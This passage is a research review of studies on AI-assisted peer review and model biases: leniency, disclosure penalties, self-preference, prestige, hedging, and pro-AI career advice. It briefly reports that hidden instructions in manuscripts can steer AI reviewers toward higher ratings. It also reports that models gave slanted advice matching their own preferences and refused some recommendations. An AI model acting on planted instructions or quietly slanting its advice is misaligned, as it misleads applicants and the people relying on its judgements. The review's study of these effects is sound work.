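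Their main analysis used 74,414 pairs from ICLR 2024 and 2025, because ICLR also publishes the reviews of rejected papers. The average scores suggested favouritism:

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

Sharma and colleagues checked this with a regression, in which P is 1 for an AI-assisted paper, R is 1 for an AI-assisted review, and both are otherwise 0:

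score = b₀ + b₁P + b₂R + b₃(P × R) + research area + noise

The last coefficient, b₃, is for the interaction term P × R, which equals 1 only when both the paper and the review are AI-assisted. b₃ therefore measures how much more an AI-assisted review adds to an AI-assisted paper than to an unassisted one. Without this term, the estimated effect of an AI-assisted review would be the same for every paper.

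The estimates were −0.96 for b₁, 0.25 for b₂ and 0.38 for b₃. An AI-assisted review therefore added 0.25 points to a human paper and 0.25 + 0.38 = 0.63 points to an AI-assisted one. The 95% interval for b₃ ran from 0.22 to 0.53, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 0.38-point difference.

A real interaction does not necessarily mean favouritism. Suppose AI-assisted reviews add half a point to every weak paper and nothing to strong ones, whether or not the papers were written with AI. If 80% of AI-assisted papers are weak, compared with 40% of human-written ones, these reviews will raise scores by an average of 0.4 points in the first group and 0.2 in the second. The regression would show an interaction of 0.2, even though no reviewer favoured AI-assisted papers.

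The researchers first accounted for differences between papers by comparing reviews within the 10,945 papers that had both kinds. Scores in AI-assisted reviews were 0.34 points higher than in the other reviews of the same paper if the paper was AI-assisted, and 0.24 points higher if it was not. The gap between the two groups of papers fell from 0.38 to 0.10 points, and the evidence that any gap remained was weak (p = 0.058).

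They then set aside one human review of each paper and used its score as a measure of quality. On the weakest papers, AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human ones, and this difference disappeared as quality rose. About 52% of the AI-assisted papers in this comparison were in the weakest group, against 28% of the human papers. If AI-assisted reviews scored that group 0.45 points higher and other papers no higher, the difference in shares alone would produce a gap of about 0.11 points, roughly the gap that remained.

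Sharma and colleagues concluded that AI-assisted reviews are lenient toward weak papers in general. That is the best interpretation of their data, but it doesn't rule out a small preference for AI-assisted papers. They found no significant gap within any quality group, but the two middle groups contained only 66 and 65 AI-assisted papers. A regression on papers of middling quality still gave an interaction of about 0.5 points, and these are the papers where a small difference in score is most likely to change the decision.

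The results from other conferences are also less clear than the paper's main text suggests. The main text reports no effect at NeurIPS or ICML, but the appendix reports a significant interaction of 0.18 points on a six-point scale for NeurIPS 2025 (p = 0.031). This may be chance, since NeurIPS 2024 and ICML 2025 had no significant interaction. Nearly all the available papers from these conferences had been accepted, which makes leniency towards weak papers hard to observe.

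Some of the apparent leniency may be due to harsher scoring by the human reviewers. Among the weakest papers, they scored AI-assisted ones about a point lower than the rest. If some of the human reviewers disliked machine-sounding prose, a reviewer without that dislike would look generous by comparison.

Both studies found that AI-assisted reviews give higher scores. Latona and colleagues had warned that models' preference for their own output might distort decisions, but the later study found little such preference once it compared comparable papers. In the résumé experiment by Xu and colleagues, by contrast, models strongly preferred their own summaries. The difference may arise because a paper contains much more than its prose and a human reviewer still chooses the score.

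Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* that ICLR and NeurIPS reviews that showed signs of AI use gave more space to summarising the paper and less to its originality than other reviews did. Such reviews probably give area chairs less help in recognising unusual ideas.

### Reviews written entirely by a model

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers by itself to separate the model from the person using it. For ICLR 2025, it scored human-written papers 1.62 points higher than human reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 2.25 points higher. The 0.63-point difference again looks like favouritism, but it disappeared among accepted papers.

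GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7. Scoring this way adds three or four points to a paper that deserves a 3 but none to one that deserves a 7, so any group with many weak papers gains. Reviewers who used AI at the real conference were much better than GPT-4o at distinguishing good papers from bad, perhaps because they overrode the model's scores or used it only to write up their own opinions.

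Newer models do better than GPT-4o did. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had three models review 300 papers from ICLR 2026. A hundred were rejected papers, a hundred were accepted for posters, and a hundred had earned an oral presentation, the higher honour. The table gives the median scores:

| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
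|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| People (average for each paper) | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |

All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but no model's scores distinguished oral papers from posters. The average human scores did, though this comparison favours people, since their scores contributed to the decisions and each model gave only one review per paper.

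Gemini's median score was two points above the other models' in every group, and it gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8. If one reviewer relied on Gemini and another on Claude, the papers they reviewed would be held to different standards. Criticism of missing comparisons with existing methods was also more common in the models' reviews, while criticism of computing costs was more common in reviews by people.

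### Metareviews

Sharma and colleagues found signs of substantial AI use in 49% of ICLR's metareviews for 2025. In the ICML 2026 survey by Kim and colleagues, 75 of the 160 area chairs who responded said they had used a model for that work. Of the 72 who described their use, about half had the model polish their writing, and nearly as many had it combine the reviewers' opinions. Having a model combine opinions could steer a decision in the same way as a model's summary for a grant panel.

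At ICLR, papers with AI-assisted metareviews were more likely to be accepted than others with similar scores. Sharma and colleagues estimated this with a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of acceptance from a paper's average score, the spread of its scores, its research area and whether its metareview was AI-assisted. An AI-assisted metareview raised the odds by about 24%, enough to take a paper from a 50% chance of acceptance to 55%. A rise of 0.06 points in the paper's average score would have had the same effect.

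The same regression offers a rough check on the ICLR 2024 study. The average paper received 3.8 reviews, so an extra 0.14 points in one review raises its mean score by about 0.04 points. According to the regression, that should increase the odds of acceptance by about 13%. Latona and colleagues measured an increase of 13.8%, so their results on scores and acceptance are consistent.

It is less clear that AI makes area chairs lenient. When GPT-4o wrote metareviews for 230 ICLR papers by itself, it accepted only 44, all of them among the 107 that the conference had accepted. Area chairs evidently weren't just copying a model like this one. Sharma and colleagues suggest that area chairs may use AI mainly to write up acceptances, which are easier, and write rejections themselves. In that case, the use of AI would be a result of the decision rather than its cause.

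### Advice to reviewers at ICLR 2025

Experiments at live conferences can avoid some of these doubts about cause. For *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues randomly divided ICLR 2025's 11,553 papers into three equal groups. None of the reviews in the first group were eligible for AI feedback, half were in the second, and all were in the third. Of the 22,467 eligible reviews, 18,946 received feedback.

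A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each review about an hour after the reviewer submitted it. It looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and rude remarks, then privately suggested changes. It did not see the reviewer's scores. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* describes the goal as improving discussion between authors and reviewers without arguing for or against the paper under review.

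Reviewers changed 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Two researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. These pairs came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't apply to the average review.

Average changes in score did not differ significantly between the two groups of reviews. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review eligible for feedback and 30.8% of those with none, and this difference was not significant either. With about 7,700 papers in the first group and 3,850 in the second, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points. The trial therefore can't rule out an effect as large as the 3.1 points found at ICLR 2024, although the tool's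 narrow task makes an effect that large less likely.

### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence added one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review for its 2026 meeting. Each AI review was clearly labeled, contained no score or recommendation, and replaced no human reviewer. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

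The system first examined a paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance separately. It then combined its findings into a draft, criticised the draft and revised it. To test the system, its developers made 783 altered versions of published papers, using a model to insert a flaw in each. The system found 64% of the flaws, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It caught 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of the flaws in significance. Similarly, participants in the pilot most often criticised the AI reviews for poor judgement of novelty and importance.

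Every paper got an AI review, so there was no control group, and nobody can tell which decisions would have been different without one. The best evidence on the reviews' influence is a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses. Of the reviewers and senior committee members who assessed an AI review, 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not.

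That is a small share of readers, but each paper had four. If each reader had independently been that likely to change their view, at least one would have done so on 45% of papers. People may also underestimate how much advice affects them, as some participants in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment seemed to.

The AI review had more potential influence because it appeared in the first of two phases, when senior committee members decided which papers would continue. Authors could respond to it only if their paper reached the second phase. The same system also reviewed every paper, so any preference in its reviews would have applied across the whole conference. Varied human reviewers outnumbered it on every paper, so they could offset some of that effect.

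### Permission to use a model at ICML 2026

ICML 2026 provides the strongest evidence on the effects of letting reviewers use language models. The conference had two policies. The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand a paper and related work and to polish a review, but not to judge the paper. The conservative policy banned all use. Authors could require the ban, and reviewers could state a preference.

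Kim and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and randomly moved 10% of them to the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under the permissive policy. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, respectively. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher.

The researchers also randomly assigned 1,920 willing reviewers to one of the two policies, then compared their reviews on 940 papers that had at least one review from each group. The difference in scores was 0.002 points, with a 95% interval from −0.067 to 0.071.

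These results show that the choice of policy had little effect on which papers were accepted. They are weaker evidence about the effect of using a model, because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using one in a way it prohibited. Pangram, the detector that MATS used on applications, classified 48% of sampled reviews from the group randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35% from the other group.

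If that gap of 13 percentage points measures how many reviewers changed their behaviour, the experiment is consistent with AI use moving a reviewer's score by up to half a point in either direction. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported using a model, which implies a much bigger change in behaviour and would narrow the range to about a tenth of a point in either direction. The effect at ICLR 2024 was about 0.08 points when converted to ICML's shorter scale, which is within both ranges.

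Sharma and colleagues had predicted that ICML's system would let in more weak AI-assisted papers, because authors and reviewers who accepted AI would be matched with each other. The nearly equal acceptance rates do not support this, but they are averages over all papers, so which papers got in could still have changed. Enforcement of the ban had a more visible effect on authors. ICML rejected 497 papers because one of their authors had broken the ban as a reviewer.

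### Papers on AI safety

None of these studies reports a separate result for papers on AI safety. Sharma and colleagues come closest, because their regression includes an ICLR research area that combines alignment and safety with fairness, privacy and effects on society. Scores for papers in that area did not differ significantly from scores for papers on causal reasoning, the comparison area. But the regression used research area only as a control, so it can't show whether AI-assisted and human reviewers treated safety papers differently.

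The ICML experiment also left out some of the most relevant papers because it excluded the conference's separate track for position papers, which had 743 submissions. A paper arguing that companies should slow AI development would probably go to that track, where ICML banned all reviewers from using models.

Researchers could fill part of this gap with public data. They would first separate the papers on AI safety from those on fairness and privacy, then let P in Sharma and colleagues' formula stand for a safety paper instead of an AI-assisted one. If 5% of the ICLR pairs involved safety papers, and AI-assisted reviews were as common for those papers as for others, the analysis would have about an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

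They would need to compare reviews of the same paper, as before, to avoid mistaking leniency towards weak papers for a view about safety. Even then, the reviewers could cause a gap, because people who use AI to write reviews may view its dangers differently from people who refuse to. Having several models review the same papers without human help would show whether the models themselves score safety work differently.

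## Experiments on what AI reviewers react to besides the science

At real conferences, papers that got AI-assisted reviews differed from other papers, and so did their reviewers. A correspondence experiment avoids both problems by changing only one detail of a paper, such as the authors' university or what they wrote about their use of AI.

### Nine statements about the use of AI

Every submission to ICLR 2027 must include a section on how its authors used AI. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, tested whether this section affects an AI reviewer's rating. They first read the section in 160 submissions and sorted nearly all of them by the most extensive use of AI reported. AI had helped with writing in 61 papers, with code in 37, and with research tasks such as interpreting results in another 37. In 24, it had done research work largely on its own.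 No team reported working without AI.

The researchers then took 150 of the papers and replaced only the text of that section. They wrote one statement for each of the four levels. The highest-level statement described an AI research agent that planned and ran the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text, with the authors reviewing each step. Three variants of it named the agent as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers also wrote two statements with no counterpart in the real papers, one that the authors had used no AI and one that AI had done everything.

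Five of the six reviewers were language models, which rated papers both directly and after writing a full review. The sixth was Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Each reviewer read each of its assigned versions twice, for a total of 23,652 reviews costing about $1,380.

Disclosed help with writing, code or research had no significant effect on any reviewer's ratings. The average differences from the no-AI statement ranged from −0.07 to +0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, and no 95% interval extended more than 0.21 points below zero. The other two statements did lower ratings. The table shows the average change in points, using Jev's most likely rating:

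| Reviewer | Agent, rating only | Agent, after a review | All AI, rating only | All AI, after a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Jev | −0.11 | – | −2.42 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |

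Argon, Sonnet and Jev penalised the research agent significantly, and all six reviewers penalised a paper said to be wholly AI-made. When asked only for a rating, Argon marked 44 of the 147 papers down for the agent, by roughly two points each, marked 8 up and left 95 unchanged. All five language models penalised the agent less after writing a review, perhaps because they had then written more about the paper itself.

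The experiment used only one wording for each level, so a reviewer may have reacted to the phrasing rather than to the level itself. The agent statement was blunter than most real ones. The all-AI statement did not say the authors took responsibility for the content, while every other statement that reported AI use did. None of the reviewers was an OpenAI model.

A reviewer might have good reason to doubt experiments that an AI ran. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that work done almost entirely by AI made up 23.3% of submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for AI-led research, but 14.9% of accepted papers. That is about seven of the 48 accepted papers, compared with the eleven expected if acceptance rates were equal, and the difference could be due to chance. Leysen and colleagues argue that a doubtful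 reviewer should examine the code and data, whereas the reviewers in their experiment lowered the rating without checking either.

### Whether reviewers favoured their own maker's model

Jev, Haiku, Flash and Pro also rated the versions that named ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Average ratings were below the no-AI baseline in every case but one: when Haiku wrote a review of a paper credited to Claude, the average was 0.03 above it. Jev, Haiku and Flash rated the versions naming ChatGPT significantly lower than the baseline, while Pro did not significantly penalise any named model.

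Leysen and colleagues compared each name with the baseline but not with the other names, so they did not directly test whether reviewers favour their own developer's model. Their figures show no consistent sign of it. When asked only for a rating, Anthropic's Haiku took off 0.07 points for Claude and 0.17 for Gemini, while Google's Flash took off 0.12 for Gemini and 0.19 for Claude. But Google's Pro penalised Gemini more than Claude, and Flash's apparent preference disappeared when it wrote a review first.

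*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested directly whether models favour their own maker's label, and also found no general favouritism. Three current models scored the writing in four documents that Popov had written without AI. Only the file name changed, for example from "Document_from_Claude" to "Document_from_Gemini", and each model scored each combination of document and file name 152 times. Using the label of a model's own maker instead of a rival's changed the score by −0.04 points out of ten for GPT-6.1 Sol, −0.10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and +0.05 for Gemini 4 Argon.

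The effects on single documents were much larger than the averages. Claude's name lowered a book chapter's score by 0.56 points with Sonnet but raised an exam answer's score by 0.75. An institution that checked its screening model for favouritism on only one or two sample applications could therefore find bias in either direction, or none.

Older models seemed to respond more to a name's reputation than to whether the name was their own. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the text. Gemini gave its highest score to text written by ChatGPT but labeled as Claude's.

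### How a small penalty becomes a rejection

To estimate the effect on decisions, Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference at which a single AI reviewer accepts the best-rated 27.4% of papers (41 of the 150), matching ICLR's acceptance rate for 2026. They switched one accepted paper at a time to the agent statement, kept the no-AI ratings for all the others, and checked whether the switched paper was still accepted.

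Some accepted papers would fail a second review anyway, because the reviewers are inconsistent. The researchers measured this rejection rate by reviewing each accepted paper again with its statement unchanged, then subtracted it from the rate with the agent statement. For reviewers with a significant penalty, the agent statement raised the rejection rate by 8 to 18 percentage points. The effect was largest for Sonnet when it gave only a rating (95% interval 7 to 33 points).

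With Jev, the effect depended heavily on whether the researchers used its most likely rating or its expected rating, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Jev gives a paper a 60% chance of deserving an 8 and a 40% chance of deserving a 10. The most likely rating is 8 and the expected rating is 8.8. If the agent statement changed the probabilities to 11% for a 6, 60% for an 8 and 29% for a 10, the most likely rating would still be 8, but the expected rating would fall to 8.36.

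That 0.44-point drop is Jev's average. On the ordinary six-level scale, most papers kept their rating, and the statement raised the rejection rate among accepted papers by 13 percentage points. The expected rating took 111 different values, and many accepted papers were just above the cutoff, so a small drop put most of them below it. On that scale, the rejection rate rose by 77 percentage points. No conference's review form uses such a scale, but software that ranks applicants by a composite score may well do so.

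Real conferences dilute the effect because several people review each paper. If one of four reviewers relied entirely on Argon, its 0.32-point penalty after a written review would lower the paper's average score by 0.08 points. The effect on a paper's ranking also depends on how many other papers disclose an agent. If every paper disclosed one and lost the same number of points, the ranking would not change.

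The 150 papers came from 19 research areas, and the study has no separate result for AI safety. If the penalty applies there too, a safety team that let agents run its experiments and reported it would lose places to teams that understated what their agents did.

### A preference for AI text and a penalty for the label

If models favoured anything made by AI, the statement that AI had done all the work should have raised ratings. It lowered them for every reviewer, which is strong evidence against that simple account. It is no evidence against self-preference for unlabelled text, because the design removes any such preference from the comparison. A rating can be written as

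rating = quality + preference for the text + effect of the statement + noise

Two versions of a paper have the same quality and almost the same text, so subtracting one rating from the other cancels the first two terms. The experiment therefore would not detect a reviewer that added a full point to every paper that sounded like its own output.

Popov found that a model can favor its own family's writing and still mark down text credited to an AI. In a second study, three models scored 90 texts that they or their rivals had written. When no author was named, GPT-6.1 Sol scored texts from its own family 0.34 points higher than its general strictness and the writer's general quality would predict. Argon scored its own family's texts 0.55 points higher, and Sonnet scored its own 0.28 points lower. All three scored a text 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when the file name credited a language model instead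 of a person. Sol and Argon would therefore give their highest scores to text written by their own family but credited to a person.

Labels had a larger effect on judgments of literary style. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had 13 models choose between passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and GPT-4's versions of them. The models picked GPT-4's version 49% of the time without labels, 30% when it was correctly labeled as AI-written, and 64% when the labels were swapped. The figures for human readers were 55%, 48% and 62%, so the labels affected the models' choices more than people's.

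A study of whole, unlabelled papers gives some support to the idea that models prefer AI text. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had models write 100 papers on the same topics as 100 human ones. Three AI reviewers scored the AI papers 0.14 to 0.33 points higher on average. Human judges preferred the human paper in 57% of comparisons and the AI paper in 33%. However, they saw only the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had most favoured the AI paper, so some disagreement was likely. The AI papers also reported predicted results, because running the experiments would have cost too much.

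The wording of an authorship label also affects scores. Chae and colleagues found that telling judges they had written a research proposal themselves raised their scores for some qualities and lowered them for others. Telling reviewers that unnamed AI tools had written a whole paper, however, lowered every reviewer's overall rating. An applicant who hides having drafted with a model could therefore gain from the judge's preference for model-written prose, but could lose some or all of that gain by disclosing it.

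### The author's university

Conferences like ICLR hide authors' names from reviewers, but fellowships and funders usually see where an applicant has studied or worked. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) tested whether an author's affiliation affects how models rate a paper. They gave nine models 252 papers from ICLR 2025, half of them accepted, and attached an invented author from one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities. They compared the ratings of the same paper across every pairing of a highly ranked and a lower-ranked university.

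Most of the ordinary ratings were ties. The researchers therefore also calculated an expected rating from the probabilities that a model gave to each score, much like the finer reading of Jev. The table shows how often each kind of university came out ahead for accepted papers, in four of the nine models:

| Model | Ordinary rating: stronger ahead | Ordinary rating: weaker ahead | Expected rating: stronger ahead | Expected rating: weaker ahead |
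|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25% | 7% | – | – |
| QwQ 32B | 23% | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15% | 6% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2% | 1% | 57% | 28% |

All nine models favored the stronger universities. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports win rates of 64.5% to 94.2% for the stronger group, depending on the model. These figures evidently leave out ties. Llama 3.1 70B's rate of 90.5% has a 95% interval from 71% to 97%, which fits 19 wins in only 21 papers.

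The earlier version also simulated decisions at ICLR's acceptance rate. With Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, adding a stronger university turned 16.7% of rejections into acceptances and 10.3% of acceptances into rejections. Adding a weaker university turned 10.3% of rejections into acceptances and 17.5% of acceptances into rejections. Many decisions changed whichever university the researchers added, so the difference of about seven points between stronger and weaker universities measures the bias better than any of these figures alone. In the published version, models also tended to rate senior researchers higher than undergraduates, and authors with 100 papers at top venues higher than authors with none. That could hurt newcomers to AI safety, whom fellowships exist to find.

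Other audits differ on the size of the effect. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o-mini gave lower quality scores to papers from less prestigious universities in every field tested, but the effect on rejections was small and mostly uncertain. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found no effect in two openly available models reviewing 165 papers from ICLR 2026. One model's scores averaged 7.44 for prestigious universities and 7.38 for obscure ones.

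Alharbi's models may have shown no prestige bias because they were poor at telling papers apart. Without figures, they gave every group of papers, from clear rejections to clear acceptances, an average score between 7.0 and 7.2. All three audits used models from early 2025 or before, so the effect in current models is unknown.

### Confident wording and research on risks

The way a paper is written can sway an AI reviewer even when no author is named. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 reword 504 ICLR 2026 papers to sound more confident or more cautious without changing their findings. All six AI reviewers gave the confident version the higher score 1.3 to 7 times as often as the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21% of the papers only in the confident version and 3% only in the cautious one. Making the English sound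 native or non-native had no significant effect.

The cautious versions contained about nine times as many hedging words as the originals, and all six reviewers scored them lower. Only two scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. The reviewers therefore mainly penalised heavy hedging. This could hurt oversight researchers, who often have to report that a test for a dangerous ability was inconclusive.

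Outsiders can also steer an AI reviewer by hiding instructions in a manuscript to raise its rating, according to earlier research cited by Leysen and colleagues.

Models also criticise appendices more than human reviewers do. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, found that four current GPT and Claude models drew 62% of their criticisms of ICLR 2027 papers at least partly from the appendix, compared with 8% for human reviewers in earlier years. The share rose to 28% in the reviews people posted for ICLR 2027, probably because many of those reviewers had used such models. The study did not measure scores, but a team that documents its tests at length may give an AI reviewer more to criticise.

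The finding closest to oversight work is that AI reviewers gave lower scores to papers about the risks and failures of models, such as audits for bias and studies of how to bypass safeguards. Li and colleagues noticed that many of the human-written papers that AI reviewers kept rejecting, even after several revisions, were of this kind. They matched such papers with papers proposing new methods that had received the same scores from human reviewers. The three AI reviewers scored the papers on risks and failures 0.31 to 0.48 points lower.

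Some of that gap may come from how the researchers found the pattern. If they drew the comparison from papers the models had already rejected repeatedly, those papers would score below their matches whatever their subject. It would be fairer to choose the papers by topic before any model scored them. If the gap remained, it would be a more serious problem for the oversight workforce than a preference for famous universities, because a large part of that workforce's job is finding faults in AI systems.

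## Whether models favour AI as a subject and a career

Language models could influence who works in AI oversight before anyone applies, because people ask them what to study and which jobs to look for. A model with a pro-AI bias might draw more people, and different kinds of people, into the field. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) looked for this bias in four closed models, which are available only through their developers' services, and seven open-weight models, which anyone can download.

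### Open requests for advice

The first experiment asked each model for ranked lists of five, such as the five best fields to study or the five most promising career paths. It covered investments, study, careers and startups, with 25 prompts on each. No prompt mentioned AI or described the person asking. AI appeared in 75% of the 1,100 lists, usually in first place:

| Subject of the prompt | Lists that included AI | AI's average position when included |
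|---|---|---|
| Startups | 99% | 1.02 |
| Study | 99% | 1.07 |
| Careers | 61% | 1.74 |
| Investments | 41% | 1.32 |

The prompts all asked what was best or most promising at the moment, which encouraged fashionable answers. The researchers also counted any item with a term such as "machine learning" or a compound beginning with "AI", so they would count an AI-powered bookkeeping program as an AI startup, and would also count a recommendation to work in AI safety.

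### Salaries and graduates

In the second experiment, the models estimated salaries for 2,004 jobs from US applications for H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled workers from abroad. Half the jobs had titles that indicated AI work. The researchers matched these with other jobs that had the same year, occupation, state, industry and wage level. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others, a gap of 7.5 percentage points.

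To test whether the titles caused this gap, Trabelsi and colleagues took each job in 495 matched pairs and compared the salaries predicted under both titles, keeping the job's other details the same. The AI title raised the predicted salary by about 10% (95% interval 9% to 11%).

The benchmark wages for the AI jobs in these pairs were only about 2.7% higher, so by this measure the title raised the models' estimates too much. But the benchmark is the prevailing wage, a typical wage for the job's occupation, area and level that the employer must at least match. It depends little on the exact title, and actual pay can be higher. If employers pay machine-learning engineers well above the prevailing wage, the models' estimates could be accurate and still look too high.

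The third experiment used US government data on how many degrees and certificates college programmes awarded from 2022 to 2024. The models estimated this number for 304 yearly records from AI programmes and 304 from other computing programmes at similar colleges. They were given the previous year's number, but not the name of the college. About a third of the records showed no awards at all, so the researchers measured error with a ratio that also works for zero:

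(estimated awards + 1) / (actual awards + 1)

This ratio was 28% higher for AI programmes than for matched programmes (95% interval 13% to 46%). For example, if the models correctly estimated nine awards for a computer science programme, they would estimate about 12 for a similar AI programme that had also made nine.

Part of the gap arose because many of the AI programmes were new. Among programmes with a record from the previous year, the gap fell to 15% and was barely distinguishable from zero. It was 18% in 2022, 8% in 2023 and 54% in 2024, and was statistically significant only in 2024. The gap may mean that models overestimate how quickly new AI degrees fill, rather than that they rate those degrees as better.

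### Differences among the models

The table compares the models across the three experiments. The last two columns show how much more each model overestimated AI jobs and programmes than matched ones:

| Model | Lists that included AI | Salaries (points) | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85% | 7.4 | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79% | 8.0 | 92% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82% | 4.6 | 13% |
| Grok 4.3 | 65% | 8.1 | 9% |
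| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71% | 18.9 | 26% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 73% | 8.8 | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 4.6 | 55% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 5.8 | 22% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 57% | 5.0 | 23% |
| Qwen3 235B | 81% | 5.9 | 10% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 81% | 5.6 | 7% |

Every model favoured AI on every measure, though the five lowest figures for awards could be due to chance. But the models that favoured AI most in one experiment were often unremarkable in another. Gemma recommended AI most often, DeepSeek had the largest salary gap and Claude had the largest gap in awards. The three experiments may therefore measure different things rather than a single general preference for AI.

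An earlier version of the paper tested 17 mostly older models and found that closed models favoured AI more than open-weight ones. Closed models included AI in 88% of their lists, compared with 75% for open-weight models, and their salary gap was 10 points, compared with 4. Little of that difference remains in the newer tests, where closed models average 78% for lists and 7 points for salaries, and open-weight models average 74% and 8 points.

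### How much of this is bias

*BiasLab* reserves the word "bias" for preferences that conflict with an outside standard, such as equal-employment law, and calls models' tendency to favour AI-assisted hiring a systematic preference. The same caution applies to models' advice about what to study, because demand for AI skills is real and a good careers adviser might also recommend them. Trabelsi and colleagues didn't ask human advisers the same questions, but an adviser would probably ask about the person first, and these models put AI at the top without any information about the person.

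The third experiment in the earlier version of the paper may help explain the cause. The researchers examined how 12 open-weight models internally represent "Artificial Intelligence" and 13 other academic fields, measuring how close each field was to phrases such as "The leading academic discipline" and "The most disappointing academic discipline". On average, AI was the closest field to the positive, neutral and negative phrases alike. This suggests that AI comes up easily whenever the subject is academic fields, perhaps because so much recent text is about it. The researchers acknowledge that the measure is crude, and it doesn't prove that this closeness causes the recommendations.

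They also suggest that later stages of training may reward models for choosing AI as a safe, modern-sounding answer that users rate as helpful. Testing this would require training records that developers of closed models don't publish.

### Changing who applies

None of these experiments measured whether anyone followed a model's advice, but some evidence suggests that models' preferences affect the advice they give. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that five leading models gave donation advice in line with their stated preferences without being told to act on them. The models also refused more often to recommend donations to recipients they ranked lower. Their preferences had no consistent effect on their performance on other tasks, so a model could give slanted advice while doing its ordinary work normally.

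Whoever writes a model's instructions can bias its career advice. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a model with a biased prompt recommended occupations that matched gender stereotypes in 74% of career essays, compared with 35% with a neutral prompt. A company that ran a careers service could use the same method to steer students towards building AI and away from regulating it.

Models' advice on where to study can also favour a few countries. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) tested three open-weight models with 10,800 queries that described users of 40 nationalities. Between 52% and 80% of the recommendations were for institutions in the United States and the United Kingdom. If students followed such advice, oversight bodies in other countries might have fewer locally trained applicants.

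More interest in AI would not necessarily weaken oversight, because some newcomers would go into safety work. Suppose 10,000 people a year enter AI, of whom 9,500 build systems and 500 oversee them, a ratio of 19 to 1. If advice from models brings in another 1,000 and all of them become builders, the ratio rises to 21 to 1. If 100 of them go into oversight instead, the ratio falls to about 17 to 1. Oversight's share of the workforce grows only if newcomers choose it at a higher rate than the original 5%.

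Trabelsi and colleagues did not separate advice to build AI from advice to oversee it, and which of the two a model gives may depend on the question. In an informal test in May 2026, seven of ten set-ups of leading models ranked work on catastrophic AI risk first or second when asked for the morally best jobs. Answers to a companion question about giving money away changed noticeably with small changes in wording. Models may therefore suggest AI safety to someone who asks how to do good, and machine-learning engineering to someone who asks which careers are most promising.

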